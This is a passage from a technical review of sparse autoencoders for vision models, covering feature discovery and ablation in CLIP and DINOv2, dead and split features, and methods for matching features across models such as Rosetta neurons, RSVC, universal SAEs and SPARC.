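where $\hat{x}_{1:l_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $l_j$ features only. The first few features have to explain as much as they can without help, which favors broad properties, and later ones add detail. *CFM* (2026) combines this design with BatchTopK. Its SAE for CLIP's patch features has 8,192 features in six groups, with about 65 in the first and about 4,450 in the last.

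### From whole images to patches

Researchers first established SAEs as a tool for language models, and in 2024 several projects applied them to CLIP's image encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one project that used the features to edit pictures made by an image generator and another that named the features with words from CLIP's text encoder. These early SAEs described an image as a whole and could not show where in it a feature appeared.

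Lim and colleagues trained their own version, PatchSAE, on the class token and all 196 patch tokens of a CLIP ViT-B/16. It has 49,152 features, 64 times the length of the activation vector. The patches where a feature is active roughly outline what it responds to. In two pictures of hens in different styles, the same feature was active on both hens, while other features responded to a yellow color in one picture and a net in the other.

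To sort so many features, Lim and colleagues recorded how often and how strongly each one is active, and used entropy to measure how widely its strongest images are spread across ImageNet classes. If $p_c$ is class $c$'s share of a feature's total activation, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is 0 when all the images belong to one class. Features with low entropy tended to represent a specific class, and frequent features with high entropy often represented a style. Many rare, weak features with high entropy had no recognizable meaning, so a large dictionary can have far fewer usable features than total features.

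Researchers can also use a single SAE to compare two versions of one model. Lim and colleagues ran PatchSAE on CLIP before and after a few added tokens adapted it to new classification tasks. Most of the accuracy gain came from linking existing features to the new classes, with little change in which features were active.

### The recipe of Stevens and colleagues

Stevens and colleagues applied one procedure to both CLIP and DINOv2, which makes their study a useful model for comparisons:

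1. Run the images of ImageNet-1K, about 1.2 million, through a 12-layer ViT and save the patch tokens from layer 11.
2. Subtract the average vector and scale every vector to length 1.
3. Train a ReLU SAE with 24,576 features, 32 times the vector's length of 768, on 100 million of these vectors.
4. For each feature, collect the image patches that activate it most.

A user can then select some patches in a new picture, such as the patches covering a bird's wing. The software adds up each feature's activations over those patches, picks the features with the highest totals and shows the images that activate each of them most. The user guesses from these images what each feature represents. Nobody has to supply a list of concepts in advance, so the search can turn up features no one thought to look for.

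Using this procedure, Stevens and colleagues reported finding country-specific features in CLIP but not in DINOv2. Each model has its own dictionary, so they had to search for matching features by hand, although other researchers have since trained dictionaries shared by several models. They also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at the resulting features, so applying the same procedure to each model still required judgment.

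### Testing a feature by changing it

The images that activate a feature suggest what it represents, but do not show whether the model uses it. Stevens and colleagues tested this in six steps:

1. Encode the activation $x$ as features $f(x)$ and compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Save the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Change the activation of one feature, for example to zero, to get $f'$.
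4. Decode the changed features to get $\hat{x}'$.
5. Add the saved error back: $x' = e + \hat{x}'$.
6. Pass $x'$ through the rest of the model and compare the output with the original one.

Step 5 ensures that only the chosen feature changes. In the towel example, setting stripes to zero gives $\hat{x}' = (1, -0.5)$. Compared with the original (4, −1), the second number has changed too, although the stripes direction has no second component. This change is only the SAE's reconstruction error. Adding back $e = (0.5, -0.5)$ gives (1.5, −1), which differs from the original only along the stripes direction. In general, the steps amount to

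$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(f' - f(x)\big).$$

With this correction, setting a feature to zero can fail to remove it completely. The first number is now 1.5, while a patch without any stripes would have 1. Shrinkage had left half a unit of stripes in the error, and step 5 added it back.

For the first test, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to tell 200 bird species apart, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. They selected the wing in a picture of a blue jay and found a feature that was most active on images showing blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a yellow-feather feature likewise changed the prediction for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, a species with a gray chest.

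The second test used DINOv2 and a classifier that assigns each patch to a category such as sand, water or bed. In a beach scene, the researchers suppressed a sand feature in every patch. The classifier then labeled the sand patches as "earth, ground" or "water", and its other labels hardly changed. Suppressing a car feature also removed a van from the classifier's output, so that feature is broader than its name.

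These edits show that the directions affect the outputs in a sensible way. But Stevens and colleagues selected the examples, and they do not report a failure rate or a control in which they removed an unrelated feature of similar strength, so it is unclear how many of the 24,576 features would pass such a test.

A changed prediction also doesn't show exactly what the feature represents. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that two features can be active on nearly the same bird pictures while one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. The researchers made the same kind of edit to patch tokens of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, then used a decoder to turn the edited tokens back into an image that showed the effect.

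To see whether this helps, Gu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a feature, then asked it which of two similar new images activates the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evidence | DINOv3, birds | SigLIP 2, birds | DINOv3, ImageNet | SigLIP 2, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
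| Strongest images and edited images | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

Most SAE studies rely on the images that activate a feature most strongly. On the NABirds dataset, these images alone left about a third of the answers wrong. Images that barely activate the feature helped more than edited images, which helped a little with birds but made predictions worse for DINOv3 on ImageNet.

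### Open tools and the number of active features

Training an SAE for every layer of every model takes a lot of work, so researchers share the SAEs they have trained. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit with hooks for more than 75 image and video transformers. Hooks are points in the code where a user can read or change an activation. The toolkit also includes more than 80 sets of trained weights, among them SAEs for all layers of the Base-size CLIP and DINO models.

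With these SAEs, Joseph and colleagues found that vision models seem to need many more active features than language models. SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 features per token, while an SAE of comparable accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 used more than 500 per patch. The original vector has 768 numbers, so a description with 500 active features is hardly shorter. TopK SAEs limited to 64 or 128 features were sparser, but some of their features still responded to unrelated things.

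The researchers offered several possible explanations. An image may contain more information per token. CLIP ViT-B/32 also cuts an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so the total numbers of active features per input are closer than the numbers per token. The training methods, too, were developed for language and may not suit images. If the right number of active features also differs between vision models, an autoencoder with the same $k$ for CLIP and DINOv2 may describe one of them better than the other.

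### Dead features

Some features in a dictionary never activate on any input. These dead features receive no training signal through the ReLU, so they cannot improve by themselves. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical TopK SAEs on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The share of dead features ranged from under 5% to over 95%. They could avoid dead features in all the language models, but in many vision and protein models even the best settings left most features dead. DINOv3 was among the worst cases.

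Simon and colleagues traced most of this to the average activation. Suppose one entry of the vector is always near 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A feature that happens to start with a weight of 0.01 on this entry gets +10 from it on every input and is always active. A feature that starts with −0.01 gets −10 and is never active, whatever the image shows. The researchers measured the problem by the ratio

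$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the predicted share of features that the ReLU kills at the start is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ when tested on 100,000 inputs. This is almost zero for $\gamma = 1$, about a third for $\gamma = 10$, and approaches one half as $\gamma$ grows. TopK can kill many more, because the same few features win on every input.

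Setting $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the center of the activations before training removes the constant part. This eliminated nearly all the dead features caused by a large average. In DINOv3, it also produced features that responded more consistently to one kind of image. Stevens and colleagues had already subtracted the average, so their comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 should be largely free of this problem.

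Another remedy revives dead features during training. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how this works for a CLIP SAE. Among features that have been inactive for many steps, the most promising are temporarily switched on, and an extra loss trains them to reconstruct what the active features missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that without countermeasures, up to 90% of features die in very wide dictionaries. Combining the extra loss with better initialization kept the figure to 7% in a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million features. But the loss helps little when $\gamma$ is high, and at least 75% of features stayed dead in Simon and colleagues' worst cases.

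Dead features can distort a comparison. If two SAEs each have 24,576 features but half of one SAE's features are dead, that SAE has only 12,288 working features. A feature may be missing because the SAE had too few working features to include it, even though the vision model represents the property.

### Split features

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into features for its digits, its letters and the ASCII characters it encodes. It argues that SAEs can't avoid splitting such hierarchies, so the split doesn't show that the model lacks the general concept.

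The penalty on activations is one reason an SAE may leave out a general feature such as "dog". Suppose a model represents a poodle as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, both activate at 1 and the total penalty is 2. A single "poodle-dog" feature, pointing halfway between the two, can reconstruct the same sum with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which gives a smaller penalty. If its dictionary is large enough, the SAE can lower its loss by learning one such feature for each breed and leaving out the general dog feature.

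Counting features is therefore a poor way to compare models. If SAEs find 40 dog features in DINOv2 and 10 in CLIP, the difference may come from the SAEs' dictionary widths or sparsity penalties. Training a second SAE on the same model can also give a different set of features. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem because their first group has too few features to give every breed its own.

### What the dictionary leaves out

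No dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the errors can lower the model's accuracy. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Prisma's SAEs by replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet, and it fell more on a dataset of flower species, from 73.3% to 69.5%. The reconstructions apparently lose some of the fine detail that distinguishes similar flowers.

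In some layers, Joseph and colleagues found that inserting the reconstruction slightly improved the model's loss instead of worsening it. They suggest that the SAE may remove noise. Another possibility is that the SAEs, which they trained only on ImageNet, drop information that is useful for other images but not for ImageNet's.

A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of SAE on patch tokens from DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP. All the SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance. But when a language model described each feature and then predicted its activations from the description, the average correlation with the true activations never exceeded 0.43. The correlations may be low partly because the test replaced the images with short captions.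 About half of all features in the ReLU SAEs were active at once, so those SAEs were hardly sparse.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related concern about SAEs for language models. Researchers tested how well groups of SAE features detect known properties, and SAEs with part of their network frozen at random values scored within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

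### Building sparse features into CLIP

Qin and colleagues made CLIP's own output sparse without using reconstruction. They trained CLIP with its final projection widened from 768 to 55,296 numbers and added a ReLU after it, so that no value could be negative. The model still learned only to match images with captions. In smaller trials, adding the ReLU without the extra width lowered accuracy, while adding width without the ReLU left every feature active. Forcing sparsity from the start with TopK or a penalty worked less well than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually.

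They trained a ViT-L/14 in this way on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, along with an ordinary CLIP model for comparison.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output features active per image | 100% | 0.66% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Average accuracy on ImageNet and five related test sets | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Finding the right COCO image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% |

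The sparse model was about as good at classification but worse at retrieval. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because it mostly captures the main subject of an image, while COCO captions often mention several things. Because most features respond to both images and text, the researchers could name them by checking which of 98,619 words activated each one most. They could also track how a feature changed during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

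Sparse CLIP can't replace SAEs for comparing existing models, because it is a new model whose features may not match those of an ordinary CLIP. Its training also depends on captions, so the same method would not work for DINOv2. The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the accuracy gains come from sparsity or the added parameters.

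## How are features in one model matched with features in another?

Researchers can match features across models by comparing how they respond to the same images. Matching them by number doesn't work because sparse autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 812 from an autoencoder trained on CLIP has nothing to do with feature 812 from one trained on DINOv2. Comparing the features' directions doesn't work either, because each model has its own coordinates. Even if both models use vectors of 768 numbers, the 50th number may rise for fur in one model and for sky in the other.

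Researchers either find each model's features separately and match them afterwards, or train a single dictionary on several models at once, so that each feature has the same index in all of them.

### Rosetta neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, matched single neurons across eight models. Five of these take images as input: a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, the ResNet-50 versions of CLIP and DINO, a DINO ViT and a masked autoencoder. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into images. Each neuron has a value at every position in an image, so its response is a map. The matching has four steps:

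1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN, and record the map of each of its neurons for every image.
2. Run the images through one of the other models, and record the maps of its neurons in all layers.
3. Resize the maps to a common size, and correlate every GAN neuron with every neuron of the other model.
4. List each neuron's five most correlated neurons in the other model, and keep a pair only if each is on the other's list.

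The correlation runs over all images and positions. If $F^{j}_{i,x}$ is the response of neuron $j$ in the first model at position $x$ of image $i$, and $G^{k}_{i,x}$ is the response of neuron $k$ in the second, it is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,x}\big(F^{j}_{i,x}-\bar F^{j}\big)\big(G^{k}_{i,x}-\bar G^{k}\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}\big(F^{j}_{i,x}-\bar F^{j}\big)^2\;\sum_{i,x}\big(G^{k}_{i,x}-\bar G^{k}\big)^2}},$$

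where the bars denote averages.

Dravid and colleagues found neurons common to many models by matching each model to the same GAN and keeping the GAN neurons that had a match in every model. They then grouped GAN neurons that matched one another, since several can respond to the same thing. This typically left about 50 concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these included the angler's head, hand and shirt, the fish, and the contours and shading.

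The GAN also helps to interpret the matches. The researchers adjusted its input until it produced images with a given response map, which showed, for example, that one neuron represented the color red rather than hats. But because every match goes through the GAN, the method misses any neuron that CLIP and DINO share but the GAN lacks.

### Why the matching rule matters

Suppose two models have three units each, with these correlations:

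| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Under the strictest version of the rule, two units match only if each is the other's most correlated partner. A1 and B1 match at 0.8, and A3 and B3 match at 0.5. A2 correlates most with B1, at 0.7, but B1 correlates more with A1, so A2 has no match, even though it may well represent nearly the same thing as A1. If the rule only required each unit to be among the other's top two partners, A2 would match both B1 and B3.

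The share of matched units therefore depends on the rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a study of language models, defines three match rates, each with a minimum similarity. With a minimum of 0.5, they give different results for the units of model A:

- The one-way rate counts every unit whose best partner is similar enough, which gives 3 out of 3.
- The mutual rate also requires each unit to be the other's best partner, which gives 2 out of 3.
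- The greedy rate pairs the most similar units first and uses each unit only once, which also gives 2 out of 3.

Another common choice is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In the example, two pairings tie with a total of 1.5. One keeps A1 with B1 and pairs A2 with B2, which have a similarity of only 0.2. The other pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2, and the latter two have a similarity of 0.3. Both pairings include a poor match, so researchers usually need a similarity threshold as well.

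The choice between nearest-neighbor and one-to-one matching can matter less with real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting values, or seeds. The two methods gave almost identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. But those SAEs reconstruct the same activations, while features of different models have no common coordinates and may correspond less exactly. Close calls like the one between A1 and A2 may therefore be more common across models.

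A high correlation also doesn't prove that two units represent the same thing. Dravid and colleagues found a pair of neurons, one in a GAN and one in a DINO model, that seemed to represent a dog's tongue. In one picture with no visible tongue, both responded where the tongue would normally be, so they may respond to the surroundings instead.

One remedy is to test whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output. For SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting how many matched pairs pass this test, alongside how many have similar directions. The share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

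### RSVC: predicting one model's features from another

Matching units one by one can miss a feature that another model spreads over several units. For example, model A might have a general dog feature, while model B has one unit for poodles and another for beagles.

| Image | A: dog | B: poodle | B: beagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beagle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

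A's dog feature has a correlation of only 0.58 with each of B's units, but it equals their sum. A method that can combine units would show that B contains all the information in A's feature.

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, do this with linear regression. Their method, RSVC, compares two models one object class at a time:

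1. For each model, collect the images it assigns to the class, and cut them into patches that mostly show a single thing.
2. Factorize each model's activations on its patches as $A \approx UW$. The rows of $W$ are the directions of ten features, and $U$ contains the strength of each feature in each patch.
3. Combine the two sets of patches, and recompute both models' feature strengths on the combined set.
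4. Predict the second model's feature strengths from the first model's activations, and the other way round.
5. Score each feature by the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

For step 4, the regression looks for the weights $M$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert A_1 M - U_2\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M\rVert_1,$$

where $n$ is the number of patches. The second term keeps most weights at zero, so that the prediction uses only a few neurons. The score depends on the direction of the comparison. In the example above, B's units predict A's dog feature perfectly, but the dog feature can't distinguish poodles from beagles.

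RSVC can find differences between models as well as similarities, whereas a list of Rosetta neurons contains only what models share. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this by training two ResNet-18 models on bird photos, some of which had a small pink square added. The square appeared on 70% of the common eider pictures and on no other species in the first model's training data, but on half of all pictures regardless of species in the second's, so it helped only the first model identify a species. RSVC detected this difference. The first model learned a feature for the square, and the second model's activations predicted that feature with a score near zero, but they predicted two of the first model's other features with high scores.

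They found a less artificial difference between a ResNet-50 and a small ViT, both trained on ImageNet. One of the ResNet's features for the class "barbell" responds to hands lifting a barbell. When the ViT's activations were used to predict this feature's response, the prediction was too high for weight plates and other gym equipment and too low for people near the equipment. The researchers concluded that this ViT doesn't represent hands lifting weights. They looked at the errors because two features can respond most strongly to the same images and still be unrelated on all other images.

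To find out whether such differences affect the classifier's decisions, they replaced the actual strengths of one feature with the predicted ones and passed the reconstructed activations to the classifier. Worse predictions changed its decisions more often if the feature was important to the classifier, but made little difference otherwise.

A high RSVC score means less than a match between two units, because it shows only that a linear combination of the first model's neurons contains the information. The first model need not have a separate feature for it. The method also needs models that assign images to classes, so Kondapaneni and colleagues had to train DINO and a masked autoencoder further on labeled bird photos before comparing them. This extra training may have changed the models' features.

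### Universal SAEs: one dictionary for several models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same list of 6,144 features. Each feature therefore has a different direction in each model but is supposed to represent the same thing in all three.

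This requires patch tokens that correspond to the same part of the image. The researchers dropped the class tokens, which SigLIP doesn't have, and resampled DINOv2's grid of patches to match the others. They also rescaled each model's activations so that none dominated because of its larger values. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Pick one model $i$ at random and take its activations $A^{(i)}$ on a batch of images.
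2. Encode them with that model's encoder, keeping only the $K$ strongest features per patch:
$$Z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b_{\text{pre}}^{(i)})\big).$$
3. Decode $Z$ with every model's decoder to reconstruct the activations of all models on the same images: $\hat A^{(j)} = Z D^{(j)}$.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors:
$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\rVert_F.$$
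5. Update only the encoder and decoder of model $i$.

For example, if SigLIP is picked, its encoder turns a patch showing a dog's ear into a few active features. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own model's vector for that patch from those features. If SigLIP's encoder uses feature 40 for ears but DINOv2's decoder uses feature 812, DINOv2's vector is reconstructed poorly, and training pushes SigLIP's encoder towards using 812 for ears. Updating all three pairs at every step would take more memory and computation, and sampling only one model to encode and one to decode made training slow.

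The researchers also generated an image for each model that activates the same feature as strongly as possible, to check visually whether the feature means the same thing across models. For a feature that responds to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds, so the same feature number doesn't guarantee exactly the same meaning.

### Firing entropy and co-fire proportion

Not every feature in a universal SAE is active in every model. Thasarathan and colleagues used two measures to tell how widely a feature is shared. A feature "fires" in a model when its activation on a patch exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Let $\mathcal F_k^{(i)}$ be the set of patches on which feature $k$ fires in model $i$. The firing entropy shows how evenly the firings are spread over the $M$ models:

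$$\mathrm{FE}_k = \frac{\sum_{i} q_i \log(1/q_i)}{\log M}, \qquad q_i = \frac{|\mathcal F_k^{(i)}|}{\sum_{j}|\mathcal F_k^{(j)}|},$$

where $q_i$ is model $i$'s share of the feature's firings.

It is 0 if the feature fires in only one model and 1 if it fires equally often in all of them. Suppose a feature fires 900 times in DINOv2, 50 times in SigLIP and 50 times in the ViT. The shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is

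$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.105 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 2.996}{1.099} \approx 0.36.$$

A feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third has an entropy of 0.63.

Firing entropy uses only the totals. If a feature fires on 300 patches of dogs in DINOv2, 300 patches of cars in SigLIP and 300 patches of sky in the ViT, its entropy is 1, although the three models never agree on a single patch. The co-fire proportion catches this. It is the share of a model's firings that occur on patches where the feature fires in all the models:

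$$\mathrm{CFP}_k^{(i)} = \frac{|\mathcal C_k|}{|\mathcal F_k^{(i)}|}, \qquad \mathcal C_k = \bigcap_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal F_k^{(j)}.$$

The co-fire proportion is 0 for every model in the example with dogs, cars and sky. It can also differ between models for the same feature. If the feature with counts of 900, 50 and 50 fires in all three models on the same 50 patches, its co-fire proportion is only 5.6% for DINOv2 but 100% for SigLIP and the ViT. The researchers therefore need to look at both measures, and to check the co-fire proportion for each model separately.

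### What joint training favors

A universal SAE can learn only a limited number of features, so it learns those that most reduce the total error across models. Suppose one feature would reduce the error by 3 in each of three models, including DINOv2, and another would reduce it by 6 in DINOv2 alone. An SAE trained only on DINOv2 would learn the DINOv2-only feature first, but a universal SAE would learn the shared feature first because it reduces the total error by 9. A joint dictionary can therefore make models look more alike than they are, although universal SAEs also learn some features that fire in only one model.

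Thasarathan and colleagues measured how many features of the universal SAE also appear in SAEs trained on each model separately. For each model, the features of both SAEs are directions in that model's coordinates, so the researchers could compare them directly. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5.

| Model | Universal-SAE features with a close counterpart in the separate SAE |
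|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% |
| DINOv2 | 26% |
| ViT | 38% |
| Random directions | 0% |

Counterparts were closer for the thousand features that co-fired most, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in DINOv2, 0.52 in the ViT and 0.40 in SigLIP. This fits the expectation that joint training favors what all the models represent well.

The researchers took the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that SAEs trained separately on the same model also differ from each other. If two separate SAEs for DINOv2 shared only 30% of their features, an overlap of 26% would be almost as high as one could expect. Without a second separate SAE for each model as a baseline, it is unclear how many of the unmatched features are due to joint training.

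This instability also complicates matching features after training. If a CLIP feature has no match in DINOv2's SAE, DINOv2 may lack the feature, or its SAE may have divided the same information differently. RSVC partly avoids this problem by predicting one model's features from the other model's full activations instead of its dictionary.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared the two strategies directly, though on four language models instead of vision models. They measured how strongly each feature's activations correlated between models. The correlations were 1.8 times as high with their joint dictionary as with separate SAEs matched afterwards, even though they gave each separate feature its best possible partner. This is partly to be expected, since the joint dictionary was trained to reconstruct each model's activations from those of the others. The joint dictionary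 also retained 96.6% of the variance that the separate SAEs explained, which suggests that, for these four models, sharing a dictionary left out little that the separate SAEs captured.

### SPARC: making the models choose together

The encoders in a universal SAE can select different features for the same image. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) prevents this with a rule called Global TopK. Each model's encoder gives every feature a score. SPARC adds up each feature's scores across models, picks the $k$ features with the highest totals, and makes every model use only those features. Each model keeps its own values for them, so a feature can still be stronger in one model than in another.

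SPARC also encodes all models at every step. Its loss adds the error of reconstructing each model from its own features to the error of reconstructing it from every other model's features:

$$L = \sum_{s} E\big(x^s, D_s(z^s)\big) + \lambda\sum_{s\neq t} E\big(x^t, D_t(z^s)\big),$$

where $x^s$ is the vector from model $s$, $z^s$ its feature activations, $D_s$ its decoder and $E$ a normalized squared error. With $M$ models, this takes $M^2$ decodings per step, compared with $M$ for a universal SAE.

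Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders, using one vector per image or caption. To test whether a feature means the same thing in different encoders, they took the 50 test examples that activated it most in each encoder and counted their object labels. They then measured the overlap between these counts on a scale from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical counts).

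| Method | Features active in all three encoders | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Joint selection only | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Neither | 85.7% | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 45.3% | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement comes from selecting features jointly. In the row with neither change, most features are active in all three encoders but respond to different things in each, so a feature can be active in every encoder without being shared.

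The comparison probably underrates universal SAEs, because the one tested evidently didn't fit the test's setup well. It explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's vectors when reconstructing them from DINOv2's own features, whereas Thasarathan and colleagues had reported 77% for DINOv2 on ImageNet patches. The test's setup differed from theirs in several ways, including the use of a text encoder.

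Joint selection can also create agreement that isn't in the models. Suppose three features score (5, 4, 0) in one model and (0, 4, 5) in another, and SPARC may select only one. The totals are 5, 8 and 5, so SPARC selects the second feature for both models, although it isn't the highest-scoring feature in either. The co-fire proportion then includes agreement that the selection method produced. This also affects the label overlap of 0.80 to some extent, since all three encoders' strongest examples come from the images for which SPARC selected the feature.

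Ognev and colleagues checked this by selecting features separately for each model after training. SPARC's features had the highest correlations between models under joint selection, but SharedSAE did better than SPARC when features were selected separately for each of the four language models. SPARC's average explained variance also fell from 73% to 61% with separate selection, mostly because Gemma's fell from 63% to 25%. SharedSAE avoids this problem by scaling each model's scores before adding them, so that a model with large values doesn't dominate the total, and by using only one randomly chosen model's scores to select features in half of the training steps. The sharing measures are more informative when features are selected separately for each model, whichever method produced the dictionary.

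### Good translation without matching features

A joint dictionary can translate well between models even if the models use different features. Suppose DINOv2's decoder can reconstruct the DINOv2 vector for a poodle image either from a single "poodle" feature or from "dog" and "curly fur" together. SigLIP's encoder may activate "dog" and "curly fur" while DINOv2's encoder activates "poodle". The decoder produces the same vector in both cases, so the translation is perfect, but the two models share no active features.

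Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) therefore scored translation and feature consistency separately in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, using the same three kinds of model as Thasarathan and colleagues. The scores combine several tests, including whether editing features learned in one model has the intended effect in another. The researchers also tested crosscoders, which add up the outputs of all the encoders into a single set of feature activations.

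| Method | Translation | Feature consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Universal SAE | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Crosscoder, encoders added up | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| CoSAE | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The universal SAE translates well, but its features are only moderately consistent. The crosscoder looks consistent only when the encoders' outputs are summed, which is the same kind of problem as SPARC's joint selection has. CoSAE, the researchers' own method, trains for both translation and consistency. It requires activations to be paired by image for only 1% of the data, and for the rest it only makes the overall distributions similar.

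Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model and asked which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from SAEs trained without alignment. The scores therefore reflect something people can see, although the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring features was modest.

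### Separate room for what models don't share

If a joint dictionary favors shared features, one solution is to give each model a private dictionary as well. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. Their method, GB-SAE, first maps all models' vectors to the same length with fixed random projections and encodes them with a single encoder. A learned gate $g$ then assigns each feature mostly to the shared dictionary or mostly to the private ones:

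$$\hat a_i = (g\odot z_i)\,D^{\text{sh}} + \big((1-g)\odot z_i\big)\,D_i^{\text{pr}}.$$

Here $z_i$ contains the feature activations for model $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies them elementwise by the gate. All models use the dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$, and only model $i$ uses $D_i^{\text{pr}}$. An additional loss encourages the models to activate the same shared features for the same image.

The shared and private dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance, the shared one alone 54% and the private ones alone 11%. Part of the loss measures how well the shared dictionary reconstructs the activations by itself, which pushes as much as possible into that dictionary. The low private figure is therefore weak evidence that the models have few features of their own.

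Zhu and Luo compare GB-SAE's 54% with 20% for a universal SAE and 41% for SPARC, but the figures come from different tests. For GB-SAE, they used the shared dictionary to reconstruct each model from its own features, whereas for the universal SAE and SPARC they reconstructed each model from another model's features. The GB-SAE test is easier because two models could use different parts of the shared dictionary and both still score well.

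A fairer test uses the shared features to find the same image in another model. GB-SAE did this up to a hundred times better than chance, but its success rates were still low with 50,000 images to choose from. Which features count as shared or private also depends on how strongly training pushes the gate towards 0 or 1, and this strength could be set only by trial and error.

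## Which scores allow features of different models to be compared?

Firing entropy and the co-fire proportion measure how widely several models share a feature, but a shared feature can still respond to unrelated things. To test whether CLIP's features are more monosemantic than DINOv2's, researchers need a monosemanticity score that is comparable across the two models.

### The MonoSemanticity score

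Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, call a feature monosemantic if the images that activate it resemble one another. A separate image model, the judge, determines how similar the images are. They score a feature in four steps:

1. Record how strongly the feature responds to each of $N$ images.
2. Rescale these activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image $n$ $\tilde a_n$.
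3. Encode the images with the judge, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair.
4. Average the similarities, weighting each pair by the product of its two activations:

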